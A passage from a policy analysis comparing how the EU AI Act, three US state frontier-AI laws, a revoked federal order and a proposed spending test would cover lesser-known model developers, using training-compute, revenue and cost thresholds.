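As written, the AI Act has the broadest reach of the rules that depend on training compute. Its systemic-risk threshold is a tenth of the one in South Korea and the American states, it has no revenue test, and it covers foreign developers who only offer their models for download. It probably covers both LongCat-2.0 and Composer 2, neither of which used close to 10^26 FLOP of training compute. China's registration rules apply to models of any size, but only to services offered to the public in mainland China.

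That reach is most effective when the developer has business in Europe to lose. Alibaba, for example, supplies its Qwen models to the German engineering company Siemens, which builds them into its industrial software, according to 张颖. The threat of a fine or a sales ban gives such a company good reason to answer the Commission's letters. A food-delivery company in Beijing that gives away its models' parameters has much less at stake. If it has no assets in Europe, the Commission would need foreign help to collect a fine, and China has little reason to provide it.

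A ban would also come too late for an open-weight model. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model, and Meituan could delete LongCat-2.0 from its Hugging Face page, but European companies that had already downloaded it would keep their copies. In explaining Article 52, lawmakers called early notification especially important for open-source models because compliance is harder to ensure after release. But a developer with nothing to lose in Europe has the least reason to notify early.

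If a provider doesn't notify the Commission about a model, the Commission must rely on others to report it. It has opened a secure tool for whistleblowers, and the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build on a model report its provider. These companies would notice missing documents but would rarely know how much compute was used in training. They may also be reluctant to complain about a cheap supplier. 张颖 reports that Floxy, an Estonian company, cut the cost of running its AI by about 92% when it moved to DeepSeek-V3.

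European governments have a similar conflict of interest. In June 2026 American export controls briefly took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline around the world, and many European companies concluded they needed models they could run on their own machines. Chinese open-weight models meet that need. If the Commission pushed their developers out of Europe, European companies would depend more on American developers.

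In November a group of advocacy organisations, politicians and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, sent an open letter urging EU leaders to enforce the Act fully. According to Uuk's summary, they ask the Commission to follow up its information requests with stronger measures, from evaluations to fines and market bans. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, including their compute figures, because the heaviest duties depend on what developers report about themselves.

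For open-weight models, the Commission can do part of this without the developer's help. Meituan has published enough for anyone to calculate that LongCat-2.0 is close to the threshold, and officials can download the model and test it. They could then designate it even if Meituan never replied. The designation would warn European companies that they were building on a model with systemic risk whose provider might not have assessed that risk, though it would not recall any copies.

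## California, New York and Illinois: the compute and revenue tests

The three American state laws on frontier AI rely on fixed thresholds of 10^26 operations of training compute and $500 million of annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of their definitions from California's SB 53. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate a capable model that falls below the EU's compute threshold.

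### What counts towards 10^26

All three laws apply to foundation models, which developers train on broad data and design for many kinds of task. Under the California statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a model becomes a "frontier model" once its training takes more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by training in an integer format. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. None of the three laws mentions compute used to generate synthetic data, which the European Commission counts, or runs that fail and restart.

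A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, so its duties can begin before the run finishes.

The laws are less clear about a model that two companies trained in turn. Suppose a startup downloads a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and adds 4 × 10^25 more. The result looks like a frontier model, because the total is 1.2 × 10^26. But California and New York define the developer by the computing power that "the person has used", and neither company has used 10^26. The startup could argue that its model has no frontier developer. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) leaves out that phrase, so a court there might decide differently. In the EU, the startup would clearly be the provider, because it added more than a third of the original compute.

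### Whose revenue counts

A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer", with much heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are the people or companies that control the developer, those it controls, and those under the same control, so a rich company can't avoid the test by putting its AI lab in a small subsidiary. All revenue counts, not only revenue from AI, so the test includes Meituan's delivery fees and Aramco's oil sales. SpaceX's revenue now counts towards Cursor's total, and High-Flyer's would count towards DeepSeek's if Liang Wenfeng controls both.

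*California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, warns that affiliates may include major investors. The statutory test is control, so a fund with a tenth of the shares would not normally count as an affiliate. If a fund held a majority, its revenue and that of every other company it controls would be added to the developer's total.

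The revenue test also lags behind fast-growing companies. A startup that earns $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 does not become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

### Foreign and state-owned developers

New York's law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois's registration duty uses similar wording, and California's law has no clause on territory. A foreign company that puts a model's parameters on Hugging Face makes them available to New Yorkers, which probably counts as deploying the model in New York. "Operating" could even cover a model that a New York bank runs on its own servers without the developer's knowledge.

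State-owned developers may be able to claim exemption from the New York and Illinois laws, which define a "person" as a company, a corporation or "any other nongovernmental organization". China Telecom is a corporation, but the word "other" suggests that everything on the list is nongovernmental, so it could argue that it is exempt because the Chinese government controls it. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, would have a stronger argument. California's SB 53 does not define "person" in its chapter on frontier models.

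### Duties above and below $500 million

The laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

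| Duty | Frontier developer with lower revenue | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Same |
| Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes; in Illinois from 2028 |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each model | No | Yes |
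| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Register with the state and pay a share of its costs | No | New York and Illinois |
| Pay for a yearly independent audit | No | Illinois, from 2028 |
| Main fines | None | Up to $1 million; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |

The basic facts a smaller developer must publish include the model's release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A California State Assembly analysis calls this a "high-level transparency report". The developer does not have to test the model for catastrophic risk or disclose its training compute.

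The states also cannot use their main fines against a smaller developer that ignores even these duties, because all three penalty clauses cover only large frontier developers. Whistleblower protections are stronger. California and Illinois bar any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, from punishing safety staff for reporting serious dangers, and California lets those staff sue.

Illinois also requires an independent audit, which no other state does. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden. The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report.

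### New York's register

New York opened its registration website on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the state's RAISE Act takes effect. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has set up an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

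A company registering in New York must name its main owners and three contacts, and must renew its registration every two years. New York must publish a list of registered companies, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. Illinois must publish one too. These lists will help researchers who track large runs, because every company listed will have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations or started to. The incident reports will help much less, since all three states exempt them from public records law and will publish only anonymous totals.

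The lists will omit smaller frontier developers, and the statutes do not require a company to state its compute when it registers. New York can fine a company $1,000 a day ($365,000 a year) for failing to register, on top of other penalties. That is a small sum for any company with $500 million in revenue, and the state would struggle to collect it from a company in Beijing.

### Where the earlier developers fall

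The next table sorts the developers by both tests. All compute figures are estimates, and the startups on the right presumably have revenue below $500 million.

| | Revenue above $500 million, with affiliates | Revenue below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| **Above 10^26 FLOP** | None yet; Cursor's planned model with SpaceXAI, at about 3.9 × 10^26, would belong here | None known |
| **Below 10^26 FLOP** | Cursor's Composer 2.5 (3.9 × 10^25); Aramco (1.05 × 10^25, weak evidence); Meituan (1.0 × 10^25); China Telecom (6.9 × 10^24); SK Telecom (2.6–5.2 × 10^24) | Motif (1.6 × 10^24, with an assumed token count); Covenant AI (4.8 × 10^23); INF Tech (no model known) |

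The table leaves out Jane Street and XTX Markets because their price models are not foundation models. Moonshot AI used 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, and DeepSeek used 3.3 × 10^24 to train DeepSeek-V3, so both companies belong in the bottom row, but their revenue is unclear.

The top row contains no independent developer outside the five well-known labs. Epoch AI's public estimates don't include one either, but its list dates from mid-2025, and a large company such as ByteDance could have crossed the threshold since then.

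Companies that meet the revenue test fall far short of the compute test. Meituan would have had to train LongCat-2.0 on about 347 trillion tokens, ten times as many as it used, to reach 10^26 operations. Among the earlier cases, a Korean company is more likely to meet both tests. The Korean government's planned 10,000 Vera Rubin chips could perform 10^26 operations in under four months, and SK Telecom already has enough revenue.

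Conversely, a startup could do a huge training run while earning little revenue. With 10,000 B200 chips at 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 operations would take 129 days. At the $6.80 per chip-hour that South Korea's government pays, the run would cost about $210 million, which a startup could raise from investors before it had a product to sell. The startup would have to publish basic facts about the model and report incidents, but would not need a plan for catastrophic risk.

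### Thresholds in dollars

Two earlier American proposals would have treated that startup differently, because they considered how much a developer spent on training. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, set a threshold of 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain that critics expected a growing number of ordinary models to cross it as compute costs fell. Legislators therefore added a requirement that training must also have cost at least $100 million.

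The first version of the RAISE Act used the same pair of tests (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). It also covered some models trained on a frontier model's answers, a method called distillation, if their compute cost more than $5 million. It defined a "large developer" as one that had spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models (Mondaq, *New York's RAISE Act*). The governor signed this version in December 2025 and the amended one in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendments replaced the spending tests with California's revenue test and removed the distillation clause.

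Pre-training Kimi K2.5 would cost about $8 million on H100s at $2 an hour, and American agencies accuse Moonshot of training Kimi models on answers from Claude and GPT. If they are right, that clause might have made K2.5 a frontier model even though it used only about a seventeenth of the compute in the ordinary threshold. Even then, Moonshot would have had the duties of a large developer only if its total spending on such models had passed $100 million.

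The amount of computation that corresponds to a dollar threshold changes with the price of computation. The table uses two assumed rental prices for the H100 and the Korean government's price for the B200, all at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. The last row assumes that the cost per operation on the B200 halves twice.

| Chip and hourly rent | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Compute that $100 million buys |
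|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at $2 | $14 million | $140 million | 7.1 × 10^25 |
| H100 at $4 | $28 million | $281 million | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| B200 at $6.80 | $21 million | $210 million | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| B200 after two halvings | $5.2 million | $52 million | 1.9 × 10^26 |

At today's rents, SB 1047's cost test would make no difference, since any run of 10^26 operations costs more than $100 million. On H100s, the test starts to matter once rents fall below about $1.42 an hour. If today's rents halved twice, the test would determine which models the law covered, and a developer could use up to 1.9 × 10^26 operations without having any duties under the law.

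The calculations behind the bill probably used rents close to that level. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned cites an estimate by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that a 10^26 run would cost $70–100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that a model had to meet both of the tests in the final version of the bill, and their account is more reliable than Harned's, which describes the tests as alternatives.

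The upward drift was deliberate, to keep the law focused on the most expensive models. It means that developers behind the frontier are exempt if they do the same training run later, once it is cheap enough. A cost test also needs a rule for valuing computing time on chips a company owns. China Telecom, for example, trains on machines in its own cloud business, so it could set its own internal price.

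### The federal order

Before the states acted, Executive Order 14110 required companies to report training runs above the same 10^26 threshold to the federal government. It had no revenue or cost test, so the well-funded startup in the earlier example would have had to report its run.

The order also required reports on large computing clusters. Harned gives the criteria as a single data centre with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second and network links of 100 gigabits per second. About 101,000 H100s or 44,000 B200s would reach that peak. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at this threshold could complete a 10^26-operation run in 29 days.

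Cluster reports would have helped to find unfamiliar developers, because the requirement did not depend on what the machines were computing. A trading firm with a large enough American cluster would have had to report it even if it trained only price models. But the threshold was high. INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta has about 5% of the necessary speed, and XTX's disputed Dell order about 30%, assuming eight B200s per server. Jane Street expects to have hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and might have reached the threshold if it put enough of them in one place.

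The order also left a gap for distributed training. Its provisions on foreign cloud customers counted a 10^26 run only if it took place in a data centre of that size, so a customer could have avoided them by splitting the run across smaller data centres. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended all these duties.

All three state laws let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, once state officials have approved it. SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law. Steptoe notes that members of Congress have introduced bills to override state AI laws altogether.

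### Regulating the developer instead of the model

In a paper written before Ball joined the White House's science and technology office, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose replacing the compute test with one based on the company. They accept that laws need rough proxies, but argue that training compute is becoming a worse one. In September 2024, the month of SB 1047's veto, OpenAI released o1-mini and a preview of o1, which reason at length before answering. The small o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, but almost certainly used too little training compute for SB 1047 to cover it.

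Legislators must also decide in advance how to measure training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to count the compute used for failed experiments, synthetic data, and learning that continues after release. They also imagine a developer using a covered model to find a much more efficient design, then using that design to train a second model below the threshold. States could answer these questions differently, and developers could arrange their training to stay just under the limit.

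Their other main argument is that many dangers come from how a company behaves. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, hire a saboteur, or combine two models that are each fairly safe on their own. Rules that cover one model at a time would miss these risks. Banks already face rules based on the size of the institution, partly because their products change quickly and one failure can spread through the whole firm.

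Ball and Ramakrishnan propose covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. They expect this test to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the group of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the models do. They also discuss a hybrid, in which training one model with more than 10^26 operations would bring all of a company's risky activities under the rules.

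The state laws require companies to plan for theft, internal use and incidents, but these plans need to cover only the developer's frontier models. The plans can therefore leave out a small but dangerous model from OpenAI or Google. The hybrid would cover such models without requiring anyone to measure research spending.

### A delivery firm, a state carrier and a trading firm

Meituan's research spending would probably not reach $1 billion in a year. On H100s at $2 an hour, a run the size of LongCat-2.0 would cost about $14 million. Renting 50,000 H100s for a year would cost $876 million, but Meituan's chips may be only a quarter as fast, which would put the figure closer to $219 million. Spending could pass $1 billion if the law counted the cluster's full purchase price as one year's research spending.

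It is hard to decide which of China Telecom's spending is for AI research. One $1.7 billion server order was mostly for general-purpose machines, and the company runs a large cloud business from the same data centres. Using 8,192 chips for a year at $2 per chip per hour would cost $144 million. The company could report a higher or lower figure depending on how it divided its shared costs, and an American regulator would have little chance of inspecting its accounts.

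Jane Street easily passes the $1 billion threshold, since its contract with Crusoe alone is worth about $2.6 billion a year. But Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition covers only research towards models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, so spending on price models does not count. They mention a company that uses a powerful model to make money on financial markets, but they have in mind a frontier developer that trades, not a trading firm with narrow models. Jane Street would come under the rules only if it planned to spend $1 billion on general models.

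A spending test at this level would therefore probably exempt all three companies. It would also have exempted DeepSeek in 2024, unless its chip purchases and research cost far more than the published record suggests. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, rules for the largest companies would still be necessary but might not be enough. They admit they have no very good answer, but suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

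They are more confident that deliberate evasion can be dealt with. A company might divide its research budget among several subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. This should work for a handful of well-known American firms, but it would be much harder with a foreign group whose structure regulators don't know.

### The case for keeping compute

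Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that spending is harder to check than training compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that others can verify training compute after a run. A cloud provider knows how many chip-hours a customer used but not how much the customer spent on salaries or experiments. Company accounts rarely separate research on general-purpose models from other work, so Meituan or Aramco would have to make that split before anyone could apply the spending test.

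A compute threshold is also easier to lower. At 10^25 operations, it would cover LongCat-2.0 and still leave out nearly every company. A spending threshold low enough to cover a $14 million run would also cover companies that never train a large model, because a few dozen well-paid researchers can cost that much in a year. Compute is therefore the better test for finding little-known developers, while Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach works better for supervising the largest labs once regulators know who they are.

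SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Among other things, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. A compute threshold meets the first criterion well and the second moderately, since outside estimates of compute can be wrong by a factor of three or more. The department can only make recommendations, so the legislature would have to pass a new law to change either the 10^26 threshold or the revenue test.
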